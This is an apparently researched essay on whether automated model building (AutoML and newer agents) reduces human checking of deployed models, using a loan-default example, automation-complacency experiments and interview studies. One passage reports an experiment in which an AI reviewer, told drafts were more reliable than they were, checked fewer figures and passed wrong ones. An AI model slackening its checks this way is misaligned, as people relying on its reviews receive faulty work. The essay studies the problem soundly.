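# Does automated model building weaken human scrutiny of deployed models?

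## What AutoML automates and what people are left to check

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software does some or all of the work of building a predictive model, which includes preparing the input columns (features), choosing which to use, selecting a type of model, tuning it and validating the result. Data scientists used to code all of these steps by hand. The first AutoML systems only chose the model and tuned its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Open-source tools like Auto-WEKA, Auto-sklearn and TPOT did this, and commercial platforms from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, DataRobot and H2O.ai later automated more of the steps.

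AutoML still covers some stages of a model's life better than others. In *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2021) divided that life into ten stages and observed that AutoML systems concentrated on analysis and model building, and offered little for data preparation or for monitoring a model in use. In *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Automated Machine Learning Tools*, Majidi, Openja and colleagues (2022) collected nearly 22,000 open-source GitHub projects that import such tools. They read code by hand and found that developers similarly use the tools mainly for tuning, training and evaluation.

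A person who builds a model by hand has many chances to notice faults in it. AutoML removes some of those chances, and the worry is that its users then deploy models with faults that a manual modeller would have caught. This worry combines three claims: that people check less, that they find fewer faults, and that automated building causes either of these. Evidence for one claim may not settle the others.

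### A loan model from raw data to deployment

Suppose a bank wants to predict, when a customer applies for a loan, whether that customer will default. It has a table with one row per past loan. The columns include the borrower's state, income and reason for borrowing, and a target column records whether the borrower defaulted.

With or without AutoML, a person has to assemble that table, deciding what counts as a default, which years to include and which databases to join. Microsoft's *Set up no-code Automated ML training for tabular data* requires only that the data be in a table and contain the column to predict. Neither requirement covers the date on which each entry reached the database, though that date matters a great deal. The only record of the decisions behind the table is whatever the bank's staff wrote down.

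The next step is cleaning the data. A manual modeller chooses how to fill in a missing income and records the choice in code. The AutoML tool from the data company Databricks keeps every column by default and chooses how to fill in missing values based on the column's type and content. According to Databricks' *What is AutoML?*, the tool saves the source code of every model it tries as a notebook, a document that combines code with its output. For a task like predicting loan default, though, it places only the data-exploration notebook and the best model's notebook in the user's workspace, and the user has to import the others. The notebooks include code that estimates how much each column contributes to a prediction, but this code is off by default because the calculation needs a lot of memory.

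A data scientist often drops a column because of something they know about lending, while a platform has to rely on general rules. DataRobot's *Feature lists* describes a default list that leaves out duplicate columns, reference numbers and columns with too few values. The list also leaves out any column the platform detects that seems to reveal the outcome being predicted. The removed columns are still labeled in the data table, and users can see them by switching the display to all features.

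The rows also have to be split into three groups. The model learns from the training set. The validation set is used to choose between candidate models, and the test set, which DataRobot calls the holdout, is kept aside for one final estimate of performance. That final estimate needs separate data because the best of many validation scores tends to overstate how well the chosen model performs. Suppose 100 candidate models would each be right about 80% of loans in the long run, and each is scored on the same 1,000 loans. Chance alone shifts each score by about 1.3 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000)). If those errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 83% while being no better than the rest. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller, but it tends to grow with the number of candidates, and AutoML is designed to try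 many. DataRobot's *Data partitioning and validation* gives this selection bias as the reason for the holdout.

By default, DataRobot holds out 20% of the rows and runs five-fold cross-validation on the rest. It divides those rows into five parts, trains five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the five scores. Google's default is a random split, with 80% of rows for training and 10% each for validation and testing. Google Cloud's *Train a classification or regression model* lists splitting by date under the advanced options. A manual modeller usually chooses the split in one line of code, and a random split is a common default there too.

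Model choice is where automation goes furthest. DataRobot's full Autopilot mode trains models on 16%, then 32%, then 64% of the data and ranks them on a leaderboard. DataRobot's *Model recommendation process* sets out what follows if the user has turned on automatic recommendation:

1. The platform takes the most accurate single model, ignoring blends of several models.
2. It retrains that model on a shorter list of features and keeps the new version if it scores better.
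3. It retrains the survivor on about 80% of the rows, and then on all of them.
4. It marks the result "Recommended for Deployment".

DataRobot's *Leaderboard reference* lists the recipe, features, sample size and scores for every model on the leaderboard. Someone building models by hand may keep no list of the ones they tried and dropped.

The bank therefore deploys a slightly different model from the one it tested. Google's platform does the same. According to Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data*, it takes the final metrics from one model and uses another, trained on all three sets, to serve customers. This is common when people build models by hand too, and more data usually helps. But it leaves no unseen rows, so an independent test of the deployed model needs new loans. DataRobot marks scores with an asterisk if they include rows the model has trained on, and for datasets over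 800 MB it shows no score for a model trained on all the data.

A team that builds models by hand has to decide when to review a deployed model and when to rebuild it. DataRobot sells automated retraining, which starts on a schedule or after an event such as a drop in accuracy and uses AutoML to build and recommend a replacement.

An AutoML platform often records its steps more fully than a person would. It records much less about why a column belongs in the dataset or whether last year's borrowers resemble next year's, because no step requires anyone to address those questions.

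### Three failures that raise no error

Those gaps matter for three kinds of fault in particular.

Leakage means building or evaluating a model with information that would not be available when the model makes real predictions. For example, the bank's table might include the number of calls each borrower received from its collections department. Borrowers who default get many calls, so the column predicts default very well, but a new applicant has had none.

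Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to later. If the bank builds its model on loans from years of low interest rates and then rates double, the same income no longer indicates the same ability to repay.

A fairness failure occurs when errors or burdens fall unequally on different groups in a way that the law or the deployer's own standard rejects. The loan model might turn down reliable borrowers from one ethnic group twice as often as other reliable borrowers, even though its overall accuracy looks fine.

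These defects typically trigger no error message, failed test or other visible sign. An ordinary test set does little to reveal them, because the collections column is in the test rows too, a random split draws its test loans from the same low-rate years, and a single accuracy figure averages over the groups. DataRobot's documentation calls the holdout the final check for leakage, but "leakage" there has a narrower meaning, which is scores that look too good because the platform chose features using rows it later scored on. Untouched rows expose that problem, but they cannot show that a column will be empty on the day a customer applies.

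People are left to check mostly what the table does not contain, such as when a clerk filled in a field, who will apply next year, or which differences between groups the bank may not accept.

### What counts as scrutiny

Scrutiny here means human checking that could reveal a fault in a model and change the decision to deploy or keep it. A researcher can measure whether someone makes a relevant check, whether the check finds the fault, and whether the finding changes the decision. For example, a researcher could plant the collections column in a dataset and count how many people ask when the bank records collections calls, how many identify the column as leakage, and how many then remove it or refuse to deploy the model.

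The outcomes need separate counts because the chance of stopping a fault is a product:

P(stopped) = P(check) × P(find, given a check) × P(act, given a find)

In an invented example, half of manual modellers make the check, 60% of those find the fault, and 80% of those act on it, so 24% of faults get stopped. With AutoML, people have more free time and 80% make the check, but they know the data less well and only 30% of those find the fault. If 80% of those again act on it, 19% of faults get stopped, fewer than before even though more people check. A good study would also include sound models, because a reviewer who rejected every model would stop every fault but be of no use to the bank.

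Researchers often measure trust, satisfaction or time instead, because these are easier to measure. Trust is an attitude, and it can fall even when a model improves. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, cite an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which interacting with a model lowered people's confidence in it even when their guidance had made it more accurate. High trust is also not a fault when the model is good. Satisfaction is ambiguous, because a user may like a platform for making checks easy or for making them seem unnecessary. Hours worked are of little use unless we know how they were spent. An analyst who saves a day of tuning may use an hour of it to study the data dictionary, which increases scrutiny even though total hours fall.

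Testing whether AutoML weakens scrutiny requires comparing the same people on the same kind of task with and without automation. Existing AutoML users and manual modellers differ in training, and probably in the stakes of their projects, so comparing those two groups would not isolate the effect of automation. But when each person works both ways, anyone who catches a leaking column the first time will look for one the second time. Researchers would therefore need matched datasets with different planted faults, and a random order.

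The baseline for this comparison is manual modelling as people actually practise it. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that many data scientists neglect to write explanations in their notebooks, even though the format has a place for them. This is only weak evidence about how often manual modellers look for leakage, but it is a reason not to assume that they are careful. It is easy to show that AutoML users miss faults, but harder to show that they miss more than they would have if they had built the models by hand.

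### Experts, prototypes and people without training

The answer may also depend on who uses the platform and why. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 people who work with data and identified three uses of AutoML: automating routine work for experts, quick prototyping for people at any skill level, and enabling people to build models they otherwise could not.

The comparison above fits experts best. They can do the task by hand and know what leakage looks like, so automation might simply give them more time to look for it.

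A rough prototype that shows a client what is possible, or reveals a problem in the data early, needs little checking as long as nobody relies on it. The danger comes mostly from putting it into service, so scrutiny becomes important when someone proposes to do that. An evaluation should measure whether that decision prompts new checks.

Without AutoML, people with no training would not build a model at all, and the bank would use a specialist's model, a rule of thumb or a loan officer's judgement. Any of these could be better or worse than an unchecked AutoML model, so the fair comparison is with whichever one it replaced. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland argue that untrained users need heavy guidance and may be poorly placed to spot or correct errors. *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* (Azevedo, Quaranta and colleagues, 2024) drew on 54 academic sources and 108 from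 industry and elsewhere, and concluded that AutoML tools still require skilled users, although they are commonly sold as making such users unnecessary.

### From fixed search to agents

The tools described so far search a set of models and settings that their makers fixed in advance. In 2026 vendors are moving towards agents, which use a language model to plan the work, write the code and run it. Nucleus Research's *DSML Platform Technology Value Matrix 2026* (2026), a consultancy's market review, found agent features of some kind in every data-science platform it evaluated. Databricks has gone further, removing AutoML from version 18.0 of its machine-learning runtime, the bundle of software on which customers run their models, and now promoting an agent called Genie Code. Databricks' *Use Genie Code for data science* describes an assistant that can prepare features, train a model and tune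 it from a written request. The user approves each action before it runs, or sets the agent to approve its own actions. Databricks' *How to Build End-to-End ML Systems with Genie Code* reports that by April 2026 the agent was writing more code on the platform than people were.

Fixed search is still used, and it can be combined with agents. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), agents propose new variants of a model's components, and a conventional tuning algorithm then searches among them. The researchers tested this on 45 datasets. Still, agents have far more freedom than fixed search. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) calls the older systems rigid compared with agents, which can, in principle, implement any algorithm.

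An agent can also choose how to validate the loan model. A platform with a fixed search splits the data in a documented way, which a reviewer can look up once. An agent may write a new split for each project, so the reviewer has to read the code to find out which loans were held out.

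## Why people might check less when building is automated

Reading an agent's code to find out which loans it held out takes time, and a reviewer at the bank has to decide whether to bother. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, d is the chance that the check finds the fault, L is the loss the bank avoids by finding it, and c is the cost of the check. The formula assumes that someone acts on the finding. With invented figures of p = 0.05, d = 0.6, L = $200,000 and c = $3,000, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $6,000, or twice its cost.

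Automated building could lead people to skip this check for four reasons. A run of good results may persuade them that p is lower than it is. People who did not do the work may know too little to recognise a fault, and if d falls to 0.25, the check is worth only $2,500, which is less than it costs. They also need time to reconstruct choices they did not make, and if that raises c to $7,000, the check costs more than it is worth. Finally, a team that builds more models may not have enough reviewer hours to check them all, even if every check would be worth its cost.

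### Complacency after a run of good results

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated process that has so far seemed reliable. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that this complacency makes people miss faults. NASA's incident-reporting system had already used the word "complacency" for pilots who wrongly assumed that all was well.

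Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software detected and corrected malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same group, describes the set-up for 24 participants. Four gauges showed temperature and pressure, and 16 malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For half of the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some people and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The experimenters told everyone that the software was imperfect, but told them to concentrate on steering and fuel.

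Both groups had detected malfunctions well while practising without automation. Within about 20 minutes of using it, their detection rates differed. People whose software varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose software had constant reliability kept missing many more. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the other group. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied.

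People whose software caught only 9 of 16 malfunctions did no better at catching the ones it missed than people whose software caught 14. This fits badly with the idea that people trust automation because it gives good results, since software that misses seven faults every ten minutes should not inspire confidence. In both conditions, the software's reliability stayed constant. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that people form a view of a device when they first meet it and that repetition then strengthens the view. If that is right, an AutoML platform that behaves the same way on every project could make its users less watchful even when its results are mediocre.

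People who miss faults may also still be checking often enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way to divide attention in such a simulation and applies it to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have reduced it.

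A related idea is automation bias, which means accepting an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a fault because no warning appeared, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. The bank would make an omission error if it deployed the model with the collections column because the platform gave no warning, and a commission error if it deployed the recommended model despite evidence against it.

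Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in each. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

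*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a medical experiment that compared work with and without computer alerts. Correct alerts cut the number of prescribing errors people missed by 38% to 47%, depending on the scenario, while incorrect support raised it by 25% to 33%. Participants also accepted more than half of the false alerts. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, the engineering psychologist Chris Wickens (2021) describes this pattern by comparing automation to a tree that helps while it stands, but the taller it is, the more harm it does when it falls.

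Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi (2019) measured how much people verified prescriptions and found that they verified less when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, less verification was associated with more errors. This suggests that people find fewer faults when they check less, but it doesn't show that checking less is the cause.

### Knowledge that comes from doing the work

The argument about lost understanding is older. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person every task they do not know how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, often with little support. This is much like the position of an AutoML user who no longer tunes anything but still has to know when a clerk filled in each field.

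According to Bainbridge, operators learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing what their actions do, and they don't retain classroom teaching without practice. She reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The same could happen in modelling. A data scientist who has spent years cleaning loan tables may distrust the collections column on sight, and studies of such people would make AutoML look safer than it will be when their successors lack that experience.

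This also happens in the short term. Operators who ran plants manually used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who cleans a dataset by hand gets a similar feel for the data, and might notice that nearly every borrower in good standing has zero collections calls. An AutoML user who opens the finished leaderboard starts without that familiarity.

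Bainbridge also pointed out that a person who disagrees with a computer needs to trace back through its decisions to see where the disagreement starts. She therefore argued that a computer under close human supervision should use methods, and work at a speed, that the supervisor can follow, even if this is less efficient. An automated search over hundreds of candidate models works in a way, and at a speed, that a reviewer can't follow. Even with a full log, the reviewer has to work out which steps matter without a modeller to ask.

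She went further and called the monitor's task impossible, arguing that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, people can't rely on that judgement to decide whether to accept them. This seems too strong for model review. Someone at the bank can find out that a field is empty on the day a customer applies without being better than the platform at tuning models.

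*Ironies of Automation* draws its argument from a handful of studies of operators and pilots, so it does not show how large any of these effects would be in data science. Better evidence that effort matters comes from a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI output when a correction took extra work, and also when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. In the inequality, extra work corresponds to a higher c, and more favourable attitudes to a lower believed p.

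The fourth cause is limited reviewer time, which can reduce checking even if nobody's attitude or ability changes. If a reviewer has time for six thorough checks a month and the team builds five models, every model gets one. If AutoML lets the team build fifteen, either nine go without one or all fifteen get a less thorough check.

### How far a cockpit resembles a model review

The gauge experiment automated fault detection, so the closest counterpart at the bank is a platform's automatic checks, which are a good match. While busy with other work, the user has to notice any leaking column that those checks miss.

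In most other respects, reviewing a model differs from the participants' monitoring task. They had ten seconds to respond to a pointer drifting off centre before the computer reset it, but anyone who looked could see the drift. A reviewer has days to find a leaking column, but it looks like any other column, so the reviewer has to think of checking for leakage. The well-known finding that people cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour has little bearing on reviewers, who can take breaks.

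Participants also got feedback when they caught a malfunction, because the pointer jumped back to the centre. A bank, by contrast, may learn that its loan model is faulty only when borrowers default a year later, and may never learn that the model turned down reliable applicants. A mistaken belief about p is therefore more likely to persist.

A model review usually ends in a single decision to accept or reject a recommendation, so the experiments on automation bias are a better guide than the flight simulation. They are still not conclusive, because the amount of work needed to check the output against the evidence differs between a prescriber who gets an alert and a data scientist who gets a model.

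Plants often tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A sign-off form for model validation could fail in the same way.

### When less checking is reasonable

Suppose the bank's models have all been fine so far, and the reviewer lowers their estimate of p from 0.05 to 0.02. The check now seems worth $2,400, less than its $3,000 cost, so the reviewer skips it. If p really has fallen to 0.02, perhaps because the platform now catches most leaking columns, skipping the check is right and saves $600 on average. If p is still 0.05, each skipped check loses the bank a net $3,000 on average.

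It takes a long record of checks to show that p is below the break-even point of 0.025. If p is 0.05 and a check finds 60% of faults, each check has only a 3% chance of finding one. Ten checks in a row would come up clean 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), even if nothing had improved. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.025, the bank would need 199 clean checks in a row, since (1 − 0.025 × 0.6)¹⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A bank could reasonably accept weaker evidence, but finding no problems in a dozen models is very weak evidence.

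A year with few complaints is even weaker evidence about p if nobody was checking, because silent defects produce few complaints. A reviewer who stops checking also stops collecting the evidence that could correct a wrong estimate of p.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) formalizes similar reasoning by modelling a worker who checks drafts written by AI. The longer the worker checks a draft, the more likely they are to find a fault, but each extra minute helps less. In his example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if found, and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. While the error rate is above that threshold, a worker who knows it will sensibly check less as the AI improves. The share of drafts with missed faults stays at about 0.85%, so quality does not suffer.

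A worker who thinks the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but ends up losing 33.5 minutes once missed errors are counted. This loss assumes the true error rate is high enough that even this worker does some checking. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the effect of false confidence on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told it that drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

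How much checking is reasonable also depends on who bears the loss. L is small for an analyst who will have changed jobs before the loans go bad, but large for the bank. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modelled how better AI weakens people's incentive to make an effort. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. Spending less time may have suited the recruiters, but an employer would have been better off with the worse AI.

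When people check less, it is often impossible to tell from their behaviour alone whether they are being sensible or careless. For example, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that 400 repeat reviewers of AI agents' code approved 30.5% of it in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.6% in the later half, while their comments stayed about as detailed. Approvals may have risen because the reviewers grew lax or because the code improved.

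### The case that automation frees people to check

The opposite hypothesis is that AutoML improves scrutiny. *Visualization and Automation in Data Science* (Rogers, Anastacio and colleagues, 2024) sets out this hypothesis, drawing on a week-long seminar and a survey. Respondents expected automation to reduce the mental load of routine work, leaving people freer to understand the problem and the data. They also thought it would make methods clearer and easier to reproduce, and reduce the subjective bias people bring to preparing data and judging results. Only 11 people answered, all researchers, so the survey shows what specialists hope for rather than what happens in practice.

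The 1992 report that describes the gauge experiment also provides some experimental support. In a separate study, Parasuraman and colleagues gave 24 young adults the same three tasks and automated one of them part of the time. Automating steering or fuel management helped people respond faster to problems on the gauges. Accuracy also rose, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .06). The benefits generally shrank with practice, and people did no worse when they returned to manual control.

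People gave the attention that automation freed to the tasks they still did themselves. If AutoML works the same way, users would look less closely at tuning and more closely at where the data came from, which is where an expert could do the most good. This depends on how they use the freed time. Steering and gauges were on the same screen and needed attention, whereas nothing prompts an analyst to investigate a clerk's data entry, and a manager may prefer that the analyst build another model.

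Standardised validation is a separate benefit that does not depend on anyone using their free time well. A platform that always holds out a test set protects the bank from an analyst who forgets to. A reviewer who has learned the platform's procedure can also check the next model faster, which lowers c. But a poor default, such as splitting data randomly when it should be split by date, recurs in every project. Manual modellers make more varied mistakes, so a colleague with different habits has some chance of spotting them.

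Automated search can prevent an analyst from adjusting a model until it confirms what they expected, but it doesn't remove bias already in the data. Rogers and colleagues point out that automation relies on the assumption that the initial data are unbiased, and that it provides no way to tell what an unbiased model would look like. For example, if a loan officer's preferences decided who got a loan ten years ago, they also decided who appears in the data.

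### What each explanation predicts

These explanations are compatible, and several could be true of the same team. They differ in what researchers should observe.

| Explanation | Expected observation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Checks decline with uneventful use, especially when people have other work, though the fault rate has not changed | Long-term users check as much as new ones |
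| Lost understanding | People make the check but miss the fault, above all if they have never built models by hand | People find as many faults in automated models as in their own |
| Cost of reconstruction | Checks recover when the platform makes its choices easy to trace | Clearer records leave checking unchanged |
| More models per reviewer | Checks per model fall while total checks hold steady | Checks per model stay low after the workload drops |
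| Reasonable economy | Checks fall only where faults have become rarer or cheaper, and losses from escaped faults do not outweigh the savings | People skip checks that would have paid |
| Freed time | Saved hours go into examining the data, and people find more faults | Saved hours go into building more models |

Complacency and a reasonable decision to save effort are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict fewer checks after a good record. An experimenter can separate them by planting faults, since the true probability of a fault is then known. A study in which each participant reviews only one model cannot detect the effect of having too many models to review.

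## What studies of AutoML users have found

Researchers have mostly studied AutoML users by interviewing them or by asking how much they trust the software. One team randomly assigned people to build a model by hand or with AutoML, but did not plant any faults for them to find.

### A randomised comparison of manual and automated building

In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) gave 30 professional data scientists at a multinational IT company up to 30 minutes to build a model that predicts heart disease. The data contained 13 measurements on each of 303 patients. Half the participants used AutoDS, a prototype from IBM's research division that trained up to eight models and ranked them on a leaderboard. The other half wrote Python in a notebook that already contained the data, instructions for each step and five suggested algorithms.

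The AutoDS group had models to compare after about four minutes, while the notebook group took an average of 15 minutes to produce a first one. The AutoDS models were also slightly better at distinguishing patients with heart disease from those without. Given one of each, the average AutoDS user's final model would give the patient with heart disease the higher risk score 91.9% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the notebook group, counting only the eight notebook users who finished without an error.

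The other seven notebook users each made at least one error, and none of the AutoDS users did. This is limited evidence against the worry about AutoML, because the errors were of a narrow kind. Two people never split the data, so they scored their model on the same rows they had used to train it. Others reported a different metric from the one in the instructions, which is a reporting error rather than a fault in the model. AutoDS standardises validation by splitting the data and calculating the metric itself, which prevented its users from making these errors. The researchers did not plant a leaking column, so the experiment cannot show which group would have been more likely to notice one.

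The researchers did, however, record how participants spent their time. AutoDS users spent about two minutes looking at the data while setting up the tool, then nearly 14 minutes on the leaderboard and the details of individual models. Notebook users spent about nine minutes preparing and splitting the data, though fewer than half of them looked at summary tables or graphs, and none wrote new code to explore how the values were distributed. Almost all of them said afterwards that with more time they would have explored the data further and talked to medical experts. The AutoDS users had more time, and they spent most of it comparing models. This was sensible, since they had no doctor to ask and the goal was a high score. Still, it is evidence against the hope that people who no longer have to tune models will examine the data without being prompted.

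Seven of the 15 AutoDS users submitted a model other than the top-ranked one. Some of them had spent time adjusting an earlier model and stayed with it, so not all seven choices are evidence of independent judgement.

Wang and colleagues also asked people how confident they would be about deploying their model. AutoDS users averaged 2.4 out of 5 and notebook users 3.3, even though the AutoDS users had better models and made no errors. Complacent users should have been more confident, but complacency comes from repeated, uneventful use, and these people were trying a new prototype on a single dataset.

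### What users do to check a model

Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work. Each interview lasted about an hour and centred on one project. Five of them built models by hand to compare with the automated ones. A program manager at a supply-chain company did this to make sure the predictions moved in the expected direction, while a biomedical researcher wanted to persuade collaborators that the automated model was better than a standard one.

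For *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 users, some of whom described similar habits. Three users validated results by hand. One, a software engineer in finance, scored the same customers with an established credit model and with the AutoML model, and treated a large difference as a sign of trouble. Two others monitored the search itself, one by looking at learning curves, which plot performance as training proceeds, and the other by comparing the results of several searches.

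These comparisons catch some faults much better than others. Suppose an analyst at the bank builds a simple model by hand from the same table the platform used. Both models will rely on the number of collections calls and score very well, and their agreement will reassure everyone. The second model can expose a coding mistake or an absurd prediction, but not a fault in the data that both models share. Comparison with an older model has the same weakness. If last year's model turned down reliable borrowers from one ethnic group, a new model that agrees with it probably does the same, and one that disagrees may be an improvement. Building a model by hand probably helps most when it makes the analyst go through the columns one by one.

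Trying the model on fresh cases is a stronger check, and the clearest account of a user finding a problem comes from such a test. A data scientist at a small healthcare company used a cloud tool to identify objects in videos, and the tool reported 94% accuracy. When the team tried the model outside the tool, its accuracy was far lower. They spent a couple of hours trying to work out how the tool had built it. The discrepancy eventually led the data scientist to return to manual development. Xin and colleagues do not establish the cause. The reported score may have been inflated, the new videos may have differed from the old ones, or the team may have prepared its inputs differently from the tool.

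Some users know where their tool's checks are weak. A data scientist at a travel company told Xin and colleagues that the tool detected a leaking column only if that column matched the outcome almost perfectly. The data scientist therefore arranged the data by hand before passing it to the tool.

Others use AutoML to find problems. A researcher at an electronics manufacturer ran it as a quick test of data quality, and prepared the data by hand if it turned up anomalies. An interviewee told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland about running algorithms on data that was perhaps 60% clean, which they interpret as a way to find problems before putting in much effort. Another interviewee's team used automated insights to check that its results made common sense, although executives hoped the insights would point to life-changing business decisions.

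Some checks depend on people outside the modelling team. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science*, Wang, Weisz and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 data scientists at IBM, more than half of whom worked in healthcare. One described taking results to an expert in the field, asking about anything that did not make sense, and rebuilding the model if necessary. AutoML leaves this check in place but could reduce the number of earlier conversations, such as those in which the same data scientist needed a doctor's help to build features from drug names. In a conversation like that, a bank analyst who has to ask what a column means may also learn that staff fill it in only after a default.

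### High stakes, little time

Several users said they avoid AutoML when a mistake would have serious consequences. Six of Xin and colleagues' 16 interviewees returned to building models by hand for critical projects, because they had to justify the model's design and how it reached its decisions. One of the six, who worked on detecting brand logos, could inspect everything the tool did and gave it the top rating for visibility, but still had no idea what the neural networks it designed were doing and would not approve them without hands-on experience. Some of Sun and colleagues' interviewees avoided AutoML in medicine, partly because nobody can hold a tool responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

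If teams reserve manual work for critical projects, where larger possible losses justify more care, hand-built models will get more checks for that reason alone. AutoML will then seem to reduce checking even if it has no effect.

Some people use AutoML for more than minor work. A product manager at a large retailer used it to detect fraudulent transactions, and described deploying the best model without reading up on all the details. This made it very hard to explain to business colleagues how the model had decided on a transaction. "There is a lot that you let go," the manager said. The manager gave up understanding the algorithm, but a person can test a fraud model thoroughly without knowing how it works. Bainbridge's argument does suggest that such a person will be worse at guessing where the model might fail.

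One of Sun and colleagues' interviewees, a researcher at a social network, also delegated the decision to deploy. The researcher had a tool retrain on new data in the background, and it could deploy the new model automatically if the results passed a threshold. The researcher had compared several searches to judge how well AutoML performed, so this setup may reflect a considered view of AutoML's reliability. But an accuracy threshold would not catch a leak like the one in the bank's model, because leakage inflates measured accuracy.

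Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviews contain the most direct evidence of pressure to cut inspection. A manager in consulting saw plenty of room for people to stay involved, but said that the manual part, where someone has to visualise something, was "getting cut out as much as possible". An analyst in finance expected people to spend less and less time on visualisation as their organisations grew. But only eight of the 29 interviewees were active AutoML users. Ten were experimenting with it, and 11 knew about it but had no plans to use it. The manager was one of those experimenting, so the remark describes a trend more than an established practice.

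Other remarks fit the idea that reviewers run out of time because there are more models. One of the IBM data scientists liked AutoML because it could build models that were just good enough, which would get more models into business processes. A healthcare analyst told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that the organisation wasted so much effort choosing which models to work on that it needed another predictive model to make the choice. Neither of them counted the checks each model received.

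Checking seems to be uneven once a model is in use. A manager at a large financial firm told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that models with a financial impact go through very strict governance. An analyst at another preferred to let people use whatever tools they liked and monitor which ones they chose, which would not reveal whether a particular model had gone wrong. None of the study's interviewees mentioned using dashboards to monitor AutoML models, although these are a common way to follow changes in data. In Xin and colleagues' interviews, only two of the six people working on production models reported monitoring as one of their tasks. Some of the others may have left it to colleagues; one handed the finished model to a separate operations team.

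Crisan and Fiore-Gartland point out that poorly vetted code is a problem for all software, and suggest that the novelty and complexity of AutoML may make it worse. They did not compare how the same organisations govern AutoML and hand-built models, so their interviews cannot test this suggestion.

### Why higher trust can mean worse checking

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) ran three studies to find out what information leads people to trust AutoML, reported in *Trust in AutoML*. They defined trust as confidence in a system's recommendations and willingness to act on them. One measure was whether people would deploy a model the software had built.

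In the first study, four computer science graduate students spent half an hour with each of four commercial tools and thought aloud as they worked. All four students said they did not understand what the tools were doing. They particularly wanted to know what had happened to the data and how the tools created new features.

The second study tested whether supplying that information would raise trust. Twenty students, most of them postgraduates, reviewed screenshots from IBM's commercial AutoML product, which had built four models for deciding whether to approve a loan. Each student saw two packets of screenshots in random order. The basic packet contained the raw data, performance scores and a chart of how much each feature mattered. For ten students, the other packet added charts of how the values in each column were distributed, with written explanations. For the other ten, it added a diagram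 of how the tool searches for useful new features.

Of the 20 students, 17 would not deploy any model after seeing the basic packet, while 16 would deploy one after seeing the fuller packet. Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 with the basic packet and 4.1 with the fuller one, and the students rated their own understanding at 3.6 and 4.0 on average. Seven of the ten who saw the column charts would deploy a model, compared with nine of the ten who saw the diagram, but this difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

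In the third study, the same students sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by how much it mattered for trust. Performance scores ranked first, followed by charts of performance and a description of how the tool had prepared the raw data. How the tool had split the data ranked 24th, although a score means little if the split is wrong. No card mentioned when each value entered the database or how the model performed for different groups of applicants.

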